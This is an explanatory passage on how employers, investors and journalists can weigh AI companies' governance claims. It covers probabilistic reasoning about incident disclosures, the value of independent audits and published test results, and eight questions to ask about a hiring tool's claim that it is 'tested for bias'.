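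A clean incident record is only weak evidence that a company is sound. Suppose sound companies have no serious failures to disclose, while an unsound company has a 10% chance of disclosing one each year, because it either doesn't notice most failures or keeps them to itself. A year without a disclosure should then raise confidence that a company is sound from 60% to just 62.5%. Many companies may have no good way to notice failures. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, only 2.3% of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study report a formal way to complain about AI.

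A detailed record of failures can be a better sign than an empty one. When Anthropic disclosed that its first search of transcripts had missed an incident, readers learned that it was looking for incidents, how it had searched and that its first method was inadequate. A company that had never searched would have looked better by reporting no known incidents, but readers would have learned none of this.

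Publishing full test results lets other people find mistakes without the company's permission. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much missing data mattered in New York's bias audits because employers had posted the numbers. A summary written by the company is much less useful. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about frontier AI rarely includes exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the results apply more widely and whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

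Outsiders can also run their own tests if the product is public. Anyone can ask a chatbot medical questions and partly check its developer's claims about dangerous answers. Job applicants who encounter a hiring tool once, through an employer's website, cannot test it this way.

Several pieces of evidence can add up. If each piece is twice as likely to come from a sound company as from an unsound one, a reader who starts out 60% confident that a company is sound would be 75% confident after one piece and 86% after two. But the second piece counts in full only if it is independent of the first. A safety page, an annual report and a model card that all describe the same internal test are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

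It would take about three independent pieces of evidence this strong to be nearly as convincing as a pass from the strict auditor. Even then, they might leave out what an auditor with good access could see, such as whether managers ignored a bad result. Some safeguards reduce how much people have to rely on the company's claims. For example, an applicant who can insist that a person reconsider a rejection is less exposed to a biased tool, whether or not the seller's claims are true.

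### Questions to put to a governance claim

The company that sells the hiring tool still says on its website that the tool "is tested for bias". An employer, investor or journalist could ask the following questions about that claim, most of which also apply to other internal governance claims.

1. **What would make it false?** One test three years ago would be enough to make this sentence true. Ask which groups the company compared, how it measured bias and what result would have counted as a failure.
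2. **What does it cover?** The company may have tested an older version, or used a different cut-off score from the one the employer uses.
3. **Would a careless company say the same?** If so, the sentence itself is worth almost nothing. Ask for something that would be harder for a careless company to provide, such as the full results, including the number of applicants with missing data.
4. **What went wrong, and what changed?** A company that has tested a complicated product thoroughly has usually found faults. If it can't describe any, it may not have looked very hard.
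5. **Has an outsider checked, and was that person free to reach a bad conclusion?** Ask who chose and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer could see and who decided whether to publish. Ask too whether the same reviewer has ever failed anyone.
6. **If no outsider has checked, is that unusual?** It means little if no competitor has an audit either. It should count heavily against the company if most of them do, or if this company used to publish audits and has stopped.
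7. **Who would find out if the claim were untrue?** Look for someone with both the information and the power to act on it, such as a regulator that inspects records or employees with legal protection.
8. **How bad would it be to be wrong?** Being 60% confident may be enough to try a music recommender. An employer about to screen 10,000 applicants needs a better reason to believe the seller, and can refuse to sign the contract until an auditor of its own choosing has examined the tool.
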